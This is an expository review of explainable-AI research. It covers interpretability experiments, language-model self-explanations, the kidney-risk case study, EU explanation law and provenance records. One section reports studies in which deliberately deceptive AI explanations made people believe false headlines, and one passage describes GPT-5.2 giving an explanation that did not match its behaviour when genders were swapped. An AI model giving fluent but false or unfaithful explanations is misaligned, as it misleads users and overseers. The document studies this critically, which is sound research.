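The best-known experiments on whether simpler models help people were done before today's chatbots. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four of them, in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a model.

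In the first experiment, some people saw a model that used two features (number of bathrooms and floor area), and others saw one that used eight. Some saw how much each feature added to the price, while others saw a black box. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded price, so nearly all the predictions were identical and only the presentation differed. For each apartment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own price estimate.

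People who were shown the inside of the two-feature model predicted its output best. But they did not follow it more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, even though participants would have done better on ordinary apartments, on average, by accepting the model's price. They reported slightly more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. A second experiment with lower prices replicated the other results but not this difference in confidence.

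The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the price less than people who could not.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information had overwhelmed people. In their fourth experiment, a note pointing out the odd layout almost removed the difference. People who saw how the eight-feature model worked were the worst at predicting its output, which is strong evidence that showing people how a model works is not enough to make it comprehensible.

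Simulatability therefore does not measure whether someone will notice the model's mistakes. A person can learn that the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom without asking whether a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment is worth that much. Designers who want users to catch errors have to test them on cases where the model is wrong.

### Do language models' explanations of themselves help?

Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, and researchers have recently tested whether these explanations help anyone predict the models' answers. The most encouraging results come from Mayne and colleagues, who tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answers for real records that differed from the original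 in one or two features.

The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. The normalised gain was largest on the Pima diabetes data (43%), which was also used to test MetaExplainer, and smallest on moral dilemmas (6%).

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it was avoiding active intervention because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

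Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. These explanations worked almost as well. For the GPT-5 family, for example, the normalised gain was 31.7% with other models' explanations and 35.9% with the models' own, so about nine tenths of the benefit did not require a model to have special knowledge of itself. The remaining difference may be evidence that models have some such knowledge, as Mayne and colleagues argue.

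All the predictors in this study were language models, so it does not establish that people would benefit. Hong and Roth (2026) tested both people and language models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They told 28 people that a "robot" (actually GPT-4) had answered a yes-or-no question, and asked them to predict its answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it.

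With the explanations, people's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. A change of two percentage points on 700 questions could easily be due to chance, and accuracy fell for one set of questions. The abstract's statement that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for humans therefore overstates the result.

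The language models that Hong and Roth used as judges gained far more, about 15 percentage points for the stronger judge and 30 for the weaker one. On the questions that people answered, the judge gave the same answer as the human only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. On this evidence, researchers should not treat language models as substitutes for people, even though the models are convenient to test.

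The participants' comments help explain the small gain. Explanations worked when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. In other cases, a plausible detail led people away from a correct guess. One participant read that the robot had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that it would call police work dangerous.

Smoother prose does not solve this problem. In their later study, Hong and Roth used an attribution method to find the sentence in a passage that had most influenced a model's answer. Quoting this sentence in a stiff template raised a judge's exact-match accuracy at predicting the model's answers by 10 to 17 percentage points. Having a language model turn the attributions into smoother prose raised accuracy by only about two points. The largest gains, 18 to 24 points, came from showing the judge the reasoning the models had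 written before answering. But one model's reasoning also helped the judge predict other models' answers, so much of it was probably information about the passage rather than about the model.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies odd behaviour that arises in ordinary use. In one case, the model Gemma misread a short piece of code that produced random numbers from 2 to 11, giving the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's two settings were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only one of 30 attempts.

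Karvonen and colleagues collected many such experiments and asked AI agents to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read a model's internal activity gave the agents no advantage over reading the conversation alone. The tools usually described both the feature and the behaviour, but not the causal link between them. One tool described that link for just 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Nurse B could predict the kidney tool's behaviour because the explanation connected the man's age and blood pressure to the label. A list of topics found in the model's internal activity would not have been enough.

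### Fluent explanations of false answers

The participants who became much more confident but hardly more accurate had an illusion of understanding. This illusion is worse than recognised confusion, since doctors who know they are confused can ask a colleague. It also makes people easier to mislead.

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate whether news headlines were true on a scale from 1 to 5. The participants then saw an AI system's verdict, either alone or with an explanation written by GPT-3, and could change their rating. About half the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

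In Danry and colleagues' 2024 preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not clearly better protected. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were more likely to believe the headline after reading a deceptive explanation.

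False explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, though not necessarily because they were better written or more convincing. People who already lean towards the truth have less room to change their ratings when an honest explanation agrees with them. Comparing wrong verdicts with and without explanations is more informative because it isolates what the explanation added.

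False explanations were less effective at promoting false headlines when their reasons did not support their conclusion, so people seem to have noticed some gaps in the logic. A false fact that fits the conclusion is harder to notice. The preprint contains an example in a separate set of trivia questions. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and classifies the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive.

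These explanations defended claims about the world and did not describe how a system worked, but a doctor given a wrong risk score and a fluent paragraph supporting it is in much the same position. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) argue that research on explainable AI itself creates good conditions for deceptive explanations, and demonstrate the problem in a user study.

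### Starting from what users already believe

Explanations can be made easier to follow by building them from ideas people already use. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, did this for software that detects fake product reviews. They first interviewed ten people about how they judge reviews, and found that they trusted short, plain reviews that mentioned both good and bad points and distrusted long or promotional ones.

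The researchers put these cues into instructions for a language model, which wrote explanations. They asked 166 people to compare these explanations with a display that highlighted influential words. On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favour the written explanations, the average rating was 1.31 for understandability and 1.33 for satisfaction. People often found the highlighted words arbitrary.

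The two ratings correlated at 0.99, so the questionnaire could barely distinguish understanding from satisfaction. Participants did not have to predict how the detector would classify a changed review. As with MetaExplainer, the ratings show that people liked the explanations but do not measure what they learned from them.

The method also makes false explanations likely. Under its instructions, the language model makes its own judgement of the review using the cues from the interviews, and nothing connects those cues to the trained detector's calculations. A second instruction is to write a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language". In one example, the model calls a review contradictory because the toy was a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son, although the reviewer could have bought two.

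Some of the users' beliefs were also wrong. One interviewee had thought that fake reviews were long and polished, but learned during the study that this was not always true. An explanation based on that belief would have been easy to understand but would have reinforced the mistake. It would be better to use interviews to choose the words and examples, and take the reasons from the detector.

### How often researchers test with people

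Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. They narrowed these to 253 by searching for phrases that suggested tests with people. They then read the 253 papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original total, included tests of their explanations with people.

The true share is probably higher, because the second search covered only titles and abstracts, and looked for "human" or "user" just before words such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" was not one of those words, so the search would have missed a paper that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which only one in five had tested with users.

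Many of the tests they did find were weak. Some researchers asked participants little more than "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" Others compared the new explanation with an obviously bad one, and 13 papers did not report how many people took part. Several studies tested students, although the intended users were doctors or pilots. A ten-case prediction test with a few dozen nurses would reveal more than any of these, and would cost little compared with building a model.

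### What the law requires

European law gives some people a right to an explanation they can understand. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of the agency's automated credit assessment.

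The Court decided that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to the customer's data. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The Court suggested that it could be enough to explain to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. If the agency believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

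This is a sensible standard. The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is convincing but false, and the Court's suggestion is close to what counterfactual simulation measures. But the ruling does not require companies to check that customers understand the explanation, so a company could comply in good faith with a text that most of its customers misread.

The right may not cover the kidney score. It applies to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. However, the Court ruled in 2023 that producing a score can count as such a decision if others rely on it heavily. The right probably doesn't apply when a doctor weighs the score against other evidence, but it may apply when a clinic refuses treatment to everyone below a certain score.

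Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further by also covering decisions in which a person uses an AI system's output. People whom such a decision seriously affects can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for most of the uses that Article 86 covers. The proposal did not change Article 86's starting date, but the right would have little practical effect until those definitions apply.

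Article 86 also covers only the high-risk uses listed in one of the Act's annexes, such as credit scoring, recruitment and decisions about access to public healthcare. The list does not include a kidney tool that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device, so a patient could not use the article to demand an explanation of the 66.35%.

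## Context-aware explanations

A reader can understand an explanation and still have no use for it. A doctor in a ten-minute appointment and an engineer checking the kidney model might both understand a page on how the model accounts for heart disease, but probably only the engineer needs it. To suit an explanation to the user's situation, designers have to decide what counts as part of that situation and how a program could find it out.

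### What counts as context

Researchers first needed to define context for portable devices that react to their surroundings. Some early definitions listed examples, such as location and nearby people, but gave no way to classify anything not listed. Others offered synonyms such as "environment". *Understanding and Using Context* (Dey, 2001) defines context as any information that helps to "characterise the situation of an entity". Entities include the user, the program, and any people, places or objects relevant to their interaction. A system is context-aware if it uses context to give the user something relevant to their task.

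Dey applied the definition to an electronic guide for indoor tours. The weather is not context, because the tour is indoors, but the user's companions are, because they may affect which sites are of interest. Excluding the weather is debatable, since rain can fill a museum with visitors, and designers using the definition must make such decisions themselves.

Almost anything in the hospital could count as context for the kidney score, so it helps to divide context into four parts. The first is the user's knowledge, such as whether a patient has heard of chronic kidney disease. The second is the task the user is trying to do. *Leveraging Clinical Context for User-Centered Explainability* (Chari, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) separates two tasks that the same clinician might have: reviewing a whole group of patients to see who is at risk, and choosing a treatment for one of them. The third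 is the case at hand, including the patient's A1C and current drugs. The fourth is the wider setting, including current guidelines, the hospital's mix of patients and the time available. These parts can favour different explanations. For example, a specialist in a hurry may want a shorter explanation than a curious patient with more time.

### Containing context and responding to it

An explanation can contain context, such as a patient's A1C shown beside the score. Context can also determine which explanation a user gets. For example, a program might use simpler words for a patient than for a doctor. Chari and colleagues use "context" in both senses. *Directions* defines a contextual explanation by the information it contains, but also requires all explanations to be "sensitive" to the user's context.

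A reader can check whether an explanation contains context by looking for facts about the patient or the setting. To check whether it responds to context, a tester has to change the user or the task and see whether the explanation changes appropriately.

The kidney prototype does well on the first test but less well on the second. A doctor can click on a factor to bring up questions about it, but a kidney specialist and a newly qualified family doctor would get the same answers. Wallis and Shortliffe's 1982 prototype, by contrast, adjusted the detail to the user's level but added nothing about a particular patient.

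### Finding out what the user wants to know

The simplest way to learn what people want explained is to let them ask. Lim and Dey (2009) used scenarios with four context-aware applications to collect the kinds of information people wanted, then tested in a second experiment whether receiving it would satisfy them. Their list covers a system's inputs and outputs, how it works, why it did something, why it did not do something else, what it would do if things changed, what else it is doing, how certain it is and how to control it. *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application* (Lim and Dey, 2011) describes a phone application built around eight such types of question.

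*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) adapts this approach to machine learning. Liao, Gruen and Miller started from the available explanation methods, identified the questions each could answer, and built a question bank with nine categories. Three cover the training data, the output and the system's performance. "How" concerns the model as a whole, while "why" and "why not" concern a single result. The remaining three concern changes: "what if", "how to be that" (what would have to change to get a different result) and "how to still be this" (what could change without altering the result). A doctor might ask a "how to still be this" question to find out whether a patient would still be "High Risk" after recovering from one of several conditions.

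To test the bank, Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM. The interviews produced 170 questions that users might ask, and the nine categories covered 124 of them. Of the other 46, the researchers set aside 22 that did not apply to AI products in general, such as a request to summarise an article. They used the rest to add five new forms of question. The coverage is good, but these were designers' reports of what users ask, and the designers may have misremembered the questions or tidied them up.

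The interviews also show why the same question can call for different answers. A designer of a supply-chain tool pointed out that the reason for a late delivery determines what users do next, because they can't change the weather but might fix a smaller problem with a phone call. Another, who worked on a tool for doctors, thought that recommending treatments was the wrong place to start, because doctors already know how to choose a treatment and want help with everything around that decision.

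Liao and colleagues list five things that affect what users ask: their reason for wanting an explanation, the stage of use, the type of data or algorithm, the decision, and the kind of user. They do not work out how each one changes the questions, and they conclude that designers have to investigate each application. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) turns the question bank into a procedure in which users' questions guide the choice of explanation method, the screen design and the evaluation. The paper demonstrates the procedure on a tool that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

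A user's question is better evidence of what they want to know than their profile is. A profile might record that someone is a doctor with two years' experience, and the program has to infer from this what to explain. The profile can still help with the wording of the answer.

### The kidney study

In their 2023 study of the kidney model, Chari and colleagues tried to use diabetes guidelines to answer clinicians' questions. They selected patients from a set of insurance claims covering more than five million people between 2013 and 2017. Each patient had at least two visits with a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, and a full year of insurance records before the first of those visits. The group designed the tool mainly for primary-care doctors, especially less experienced ones.

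The explanations put the patient, the prediction and the feature attributions in context. They linked the patient's medical history to the treatments that guidelines recommend, and described how a high predicted kidney risk might affect decisions, such as the choice of a diabetes drug. They also linked each diagnosis that influenced the prediction to its medical significance.

The software filled in question templates from the records of 20 patients, producing 175 questions of five types. A selection program had picked these 20 to represent the variety among high-risk patients. Fifteen of them were 55 or older when their diabetes began.

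| Type of question | Example | Source of the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes summary | What is the patient's A1C? | Patient's record | Simple lookup, not tested |
| Risk summary | How does the patient's risk compare with the population's? | Risk model and population figures | Simple lookup, not tested |
| Factors behind the score | What can be done for high blood pressure? | Guidelines | Mean average precision 0.438 (71 questions) |
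| Medication | What do the guidelines state about this patient's drug? | Record and guidelines | Mean average precision 0.821 (6 questions) |
| Laboratory values | What should be done if A1C is above 10? | Record and guidelines | Accuracy 0.78 (18 comparisons) |

For the last three types, the group used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and four variants trained on scientific or medical text. Each model searched the American Diabetes Association's 2021 guidelines for passages that seemed to answer the question. BERT alone sometimes missed the subject, and once returned a sentence about dementia for a question about an abdominal hernia. The group therefore added a tool that recognises the names of diseases and drugs. They also used a medical hierarchy to count the steps between the disease in the question and the one in the passage, so that advice on respiratory diseases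 in general could answer a question about asthma. A separate rule checked whether a patient's laboratory value fell within the range in the passage.

Mean average precision ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system ranks relevant passages near the top. The added medical knowledge raised BERT's score on the disease questions from 0.390 to 0.438, but its first answer was still relevant less than half the time. Results were much better on the drug questions, perhaps because guidelines mention drugs by name, but there were only six such questions. For the laboratory values, the separate rows of the results add up to 15 correct out of 18, which is 0.83 rather than the reported 0.78. All three errors were out-of-range values classified as within range.

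The study's first author wrote the answer key. For the 12 questions whose answers a medical expert had validated, the best score was only 0.296.

These language models are long out of date. BERT could process a few hundred words at a time and copy out a passage, whereas a current model can process a whole guideline and write an answer about the patient. The accuracy figures are therefore of little use in judging what a hospital could build today, but the clinicians' requests remain more relevant.

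### What four clinicians wanted

Four medical experts tried the prototype in separate sessions. Each saw three of the 20 patients, imagined preparing to treat them, and thought aloud while a researcher operated the screen. All four saw value in connecting the kidney risk to the patient's other conditions and to the guidelines.

They also found much missing from the screen. Most wanted it to separate factors a doctor can change from those, like age, that nobody can. They asked whether any suggested drug would be unsafe for the patient, and whether the patient's current drugs could harm the kidneys. They wanted dates for the diagnoses and the trend in kidney function, not just a list of conditions. One asked how haemorrhoids were linked to the circulatory system, the category the software had put them in.

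Chari and colleagues sorted the comments into four themes with twelve sub-themes, and judged that their data sources could address six. These six included all three sub-themes on the value of context, but only one of three in each of the other themes: what the doctor can act on, connections to the patient's data, and connections to outside knowledge. They conclude that the explanations improve clinicians' confidence, but they did not measure confidence in the sessions or compare decisions with and without the explanations. Since there were only four participants, the sessions are better evidence of what to build next than of whether the explanations improve confidence.

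A more serious problem was that the risk model itself predicted poorly, according to the results in the appendix. Given one patient who developed kidney disease and one who did not, the network gave the first a higher score about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It flagged 97.7% of the patients who developed the disease, but only 13.9% of all the patients it flagged went on to develop it.

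The network's predicted probabilities were also badly wrong. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for disease and 0 for no disease, so lower is better. The network scored 0.621, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by predicting 50% for everyone. Chari and colleagues give its "high brier-score" as a reason for choosing it, apparently thinking that higher is better. Logistic regression scored 0.127 and ranked patients almost as well as the network, which strengthens Rudin's case for reporting a readable model's results alongside those of a black box.

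A score of 66.35% from this network therefore does not mean a two-in-three chance of kidney disease, and the true chance is probably far lower. A doctor could not learn this from any guideline passage. Context may even make a bad score more convincing. One clinician asked how a skull fracture raises the risk of kidney disease. There may be no medical answer, because a weak model can pick up chance patterns, and a system that responded with medical literature could help the doctor to rationalise such a pattern.

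### One score, three readers

The table gives three explanations of the same score. The patient's A1C of 10.4% and the main factors are invented, while the facts about the model and the advice on insulin come from the study.

| | Doctor | Patient | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What should I do about this score? | Are my kidneys failing? | Can we use this tool for all our patients? |
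| Explanation | Age and high blood pressure raised the score most. The model did not use laboratory results. The latest A1C was 10.4%, and the guideline suggests considering insulin early when it is above 10%. | A computer program flagged you for a kidney check. This does not mean that you have kidney disease. High blood pressure was one of the main reasons, and treatment can lower it. | The developers used records of insured people who were 19 to 64 when diagnosed with diabetes. Overall accuracy does not show whether the tool works equally well for men and women, so test it on our own records first. |
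| Included for everyone | About six in seven people flagged in the developers' test did not develop the disease within a year. | The same | The same |

The choice of facts, the vocabulary and the suggested next step can change with the context, but what the score predicts, the reasons for it, the information the model lacked and how often the score is wrong must stay the same. It is reasonable to leave age out of the first explanation to a patient because the patient can't change it, but it would be false to say that blood pressure was the only reason. If the patient asks whether age mattered, the answer has to be yes.

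### Training a program to suit its listener

A person wrote those three versions by hand. In *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a guessing game to train a program to adapt its own explanations. An image classifier gives a picture a label, such as "American goldfinch". A second model, the speaker, picks a few claims from a fixed list, such as "yellow belly: yes" or "black wing: yes". A third model, the listener, sees only those claims and tries to guess the classifier's label.

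The speaker's explanations are ranked by a score that amounts to

score = fidelity + α × log(probability the listener gives to the classifier's label)

Fidelity here is the share of claims that are true of the picture. Correctly saying that a feature is absent earns less credit, because any one bird lacks most of the features on the list. α (alpha) sets how much the listener's success matters. If α is 0, the speaker only has to say true things. Teneggi and colleagues mostly used 0.2. In each round, the speaker produces four candidate explanations for a picture and learns to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair. The listener then trains on the new explanations before the next round.

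With 200 kinds of bird and six claims per explanation, listeners correctly guessed the classifier's label 13% of the time when α was 0 and 53% when it was 0.2. On chest X-rays, where the label indicated whether the lungs looked abnormally cloudy, the figure rose from 85% to 99%.

For the X-rays, the researchers used simulated listeners instead of actual doctors and patients. They made the simulated doctor less certain when the claims used everyday words, and the simulated patient less certain when the claims used medical terms. The speakers learned to use each listener's preferred vocabulary without making the listeners less accurate.

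Forty people did take part in a test with birds. They read the claims without seeing the picture and chose among five species. One speaker had learned to stick to the head, colours and patterns, on the assumption that most people find bills and tails harder to judge. Its explanations did best overall, but the results varied by species:

| Bird | Truth only | Useful to the listener | Also adapted to preferred topics |
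|---|---|---|---|
| American goldfinch | 6% | 52% | 79% |
| Wilson's warbler | 44% | 60% | 36% |
| Black-and-white warbler | Not given here | 71% | 94% |

For the goldfinch, the adapted speaker mentioned the black wings and forehead, which distinguish it from the other yellow bird in the test. For Wilson's warbler, adaptation removed claims about the bill that had helped people identify the bird. The researchers had assumed the preference without asking the participants, and the assumption was wrong for this bird. The simulated listener also predicted people's performance poorly, since it identified every goldfinch from the unadapted explanations while people identified about half.

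Another weakness of the score is that usefulness can make up for falsehood. Suppose one explanation contains six true claims, but the listener gives the right label a probability of only 0.1. With α at 0.2, it scores 1 + 0.2 × log 0.1, or about 0.54. Another explanation has five true claims and one false one, and the listener gives the right label a probability of 0.95. It scores higher, at about 0.82. On the X-rays, the speakers trained to be useful did make less accurate claims than those trained only for truth. It would be safer to discard explanations with false claims first and rank the rest by usefulness.

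A claim may be true of the picture but describe something the classifier did not use in its decision. Teneggi and colleagues checked the claims against the picture and left it to future work to require that they also reflect what the classifier used.

### Adjusting during a conversation

A program that adapts to a type of listener still has to guess which type it is addressing. In one of Mathur and Desai's scenarios, a student gets the same kind of algebra problem wrong three times, and each time an AI tutor tells her to subtract 3 from both sides and then divide by 2. The steps are correct, but she is confused about which term to isolate first. Her repeated mistakes might reveal this, but her profile as a second-year undergraduate would not. A human tutor would try another approach or ask her what she thought had gone wrong.

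Mathur and Desai conclude that designers should treat users as partners whose needs change during an exchange, and should count the whole exchange as the explanation. An experiment in which people rate one finished text would not measure whether the system detected their confusion and cleared it up. They also want researchers to study timing and tone, because an accurate explanation can fail if it is too blunt or comes too late.

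Their argument is persuasive for the student, who has time for several attempts, but less so for a busy clinic. One designer told Liao and colleagues that doctors cared most about not having their workflow interrupted. A doctor may therefore prefer one good screen to several rounds of questions. Conversations are also harder to test because no two are alike. A system can also use what someone said earlier to invent a reason that sounds personal, as the travel assistant may have done.

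### The risks of tailoring

The Wilson's warbler result shows that a wrong guess about users can make an explanation worse than no adaptation at all. Profiles can also be wrong in more ordinary ways. For example, a patient who is a kidney specialist might get a paragraph on what kidneys do. The program can reduce the damage by showing users their profile and letting them change it. Dey argued in 2001 that designers cannot anticipate everything individual users need, and that users are best placed to adapt a system further. Letting users make changes works for wording and detail, but they may not notice that the program has left out a fact they needed.

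Better guesses about what a user needs require more personal information. A health app that adapts to someone's moods and habits has to store weeks of conversation about them. A hospital system that records which doctors ask for basic definitions could embarrass them or affect their careers, and doctors who know this may stop asking. Much of the benefit of tailoring needs little of this information, because the user's role and current question are enough to distinguish the three readers in the table. Designers can have the system delete both after the session.

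Designers may also be tempted to tell users what they want to hear, or what suits the company. Liao and colleagues found that product teams often worry that users trust a system too little, and want explanations to increase its use. A system trained on patients' ratings might favour explanations about blood pressure, because patients prefer them to being told that six out of seven of the model's alarms are false. Measuring what users can correctly do or predict after reading an explanation, instead of how much they like it, reduces this incentive.

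Finally, a doctor and a patient may compare the explanations they were given for the same decision and find that they differ. This is harmless if one explanation is simply more detailed, but not if they give conflicting reasons. The best protection is a shared set of facts that the designers fix before any tailoring and that the program cannot alter. For the kidney score, this set would contain the items that had to stay the same for all three readers. Every user should also be able to open the other versions of the explanation.

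Explanations that share a core can still mislead by what they leave out. Suppose age accounts for most of a patient's score and blood pressure for a little. An explanation that mentions only blood pressure may be true, but the patient may believe that tablets would remove most of the risk. The designers could require every version to include the largest factor, although this would mean telling some patients about something they cannot change. They would have to make the same choice for every other fact whose omission might mislead a reader, and each addition makes the explanation longer for everyone.

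## Provenance-enabled explanations

A shared set of facts protects readers only if the facts are right. The doctor's version of the kidney explanation gives an A1C of 10.4% and a guideline's advice on insulin. A doctor who doubts either needs to be able to trace it to its source, which provenance records are meant to make possible.

Chari and colleagues ask for the provenance of the domain knowledge a system relies on, and of the methods used to obtain it. That covers the guideline but not the blood test. A doctor could reasonably ask about the origins of four things on the screen:

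| Provenance of | The doctor's question | A mistake the record could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The case's data | Which laboratory measured this A1C, and when? | The result is two years old |
| The domain knowledge | Which edition of the guideline is this? | A newer edition gives different advice |
| The model and its training data | Whose records did the developers use? | Nobody in them was over 64 when first diagnosed with diabetes |
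| The reasoning steps | Which program ran, and on what? | The program calculated the score before the latest diagnosis entered the file |

The laboratory, the medical association, the software company and the hospital may each hold one of these records. A program needs all of them in a common format to answer a question that involves more than one record.

### Entities, activities and agents

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a format for recording provenance, called PROV, in 2013. *PROV-DM* (W3C, 2013) defines its three basic types. An entity is anything whose origins someone might want to describe, such as a file, a blood sample or an idea. An activity, such as a blood test or a program run, takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of software that bears some responsibility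 for what happened.

Entities have fixed aspects, so a car in Boston and the same car after someone has driven it to Cambridge can be two entities. Likewise, a patient's file on Monday and the same file after Tuesday's laboratory result are two entities, and the provenance record can specify which one the program scored.

Suppose the doctor's screen displays "Kidney risk 66.35%. Latest A1C 10.4%. The guideline suggests considering insulin early above 10%." The provenance of this text, leaving out times and file addresses, might look like this:

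| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| wasGeneratedBy(A1C result, blood test) | The blood test produced the result |
| wasAssociatedWith(blood test, laboratory) | The laboratory was responsible for the test |
| used(scoring, claims record) | The scoring run read the patient's age group, sex and diagnoses |
| used(scoring, risk model) | It also used the trained network |
| wasGeneratedBy(score, scoring) | The run produced the 66.35% |
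| wasDerivedFrom(passage, 2021 guideline) | The advice came from the 2021 guideline |
| used(writing, score) | The program that wrote the text read the score |
| used(writing, A1C result) | It read the A1C |
| used(writing, passage) | It read the guideline passage |
| wasGeneratedBy(text, writing) | It produced the text on the screen |
| wasAssociatedWith(writing, text program) | The text program was responsible for the writing |
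| actedOnBehalfOf(text program, hospital) | The hospital was responsible for the program |

PROV has two more core relations. One attributes an entity directly to an agent, and the other connects two activities when one used something the other produced.

A program can answer the doctor's questions by following these statements backwards from the text. It can trace the A1C to the laboratory, and the score to the claims record and the network but not to the A1C. The doctor can therefore learn that the laboratory result affected the advice on the screen but not the 66.35% score. This inference is safe only if the software recorded every input. Otherwise, the A1C may have affected the score without being recorded as an input.

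The W3C's PROV standard distinguishes use from derivation. If a painter mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, the painter's work used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. Derivation requires some influence, and PROV does not specify how to establish it. Influence is easy to establish for a blood test but harder for a neural network, which may read dozens of diagnosis codes and ignore most of them. SHAP and the other technical methods are used to find out which codes mattered, and PROV can record their results.

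W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a blogger, Betty, who suspects a mistake in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. Using the provenance record, she can trace the chart to a table of crimes grouped by region, and the table to a government dataset and a list of regions. The record also names Derek, of Chart Generators Inc, as the person who grouped the data and drew the chart. This doesn't establish whether the chart is wrong, but Betty can now see which files to compare and whom to ask.

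W3C also published the model as an ontology, *PROV-O* (2013), co-edited by Deborah McGuinness, one of Chari's co-authors. *PROV-O* includes more specific relations, such as one for quotation and one for a primary source, which is something produced by an agent with direct knowledge of the matter, like a sensor reading. The advice on insulin is a quotation from the guideline, but the guideline's committee did not discover it, so a careful record would trace it back to the clinical trials. *PROV-O* can also describe the provenance of a provenance record, so a doctor could find out whether the laboratory or the software company wrote the blood test's provenance record.

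### Facts packaged with their sources

A guideline contains hundreds of claims based on different evidence, so one provenance record for the whole document is often too coarse. Nanopublications, which Paul Groth and colleagues proposed in 2010, attach provenance to single claims. As *Nanopublication-Based Semantic Publishing and Reviewing* (2022) explains, each nanopublication has an assertion, a provenance part on how the assertion came about, and a publication part on who created the nanopublication and when.

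The provenance and publication parts are easy to confuse. If a librarian enters the finding of a 1998 trial in a database today, the provenance part should lead to the trial and its methods, and the publication part to the librarian. A program that displayed only today's date would make the 1998 evidence seem recent.

A nanopublication can have a web address that includes a code calculated from its content. If anyone changes the content, the code no longer matches, so a reader can detect the change without trusting the website.

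### Turning a record into an answer

Few doctors or patients would read a list of PROV statements. In *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2020) turned such records into sentences. They worked for three months with the ICO, the British data protection regulator, and built a simulated lender. A model estimates the probability that an applicant will fail to repay. The software rejects applications above 50%, approves those below 20%, and leaves the rest to a simulated loan officer.

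In workshops with ICO experts, the group collected questions about such decisions and sorted them into thirteen categories. Applicants might ask where the lender got their data, whether it was up to date, or whether a person was involved. The lender might need to know who selected the data or when someone last checked the model's accuracy.

The program answers each question in two steps. If an applicant asks whether the decision was fully automated, the program first runs a query to extract the relevant part of the record, including the decision, any human review and the inputs. It then fills the blanks in a prepared sentence with this information. In the group's example, the applicant reads that a credit officer reviewed the automated recommendation and based the decision on the application, the recommendation, a credit reference and a credit score.

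The query is necessary because complete records are long. The record for a single loan was too big to print in the paper, and Huynh and colleagues expect users would find much of it irrelevant or overwhelming. But whoever writes the query also decides what applicants will not see. Applicants should be able to open the rest of the record, even if few do.

One of the group's sample records illustrates a deeper limit of provenance, which can show what someone consulted without explaining their decision. An applicant with an income of $90,000 asked to borrow $35,000. The model estimated the risk of non-repayment at 35.4% and recommended approval, but the officer rejected the application. The record identifies the officer, everything the officer consulted and the lending policy that applied, but it contains no reason for overruling the recommendation. The officer was simulated, so perhaps there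 was none, but a real lender's record would have the same gap unless its software required officers to enter their reasons.

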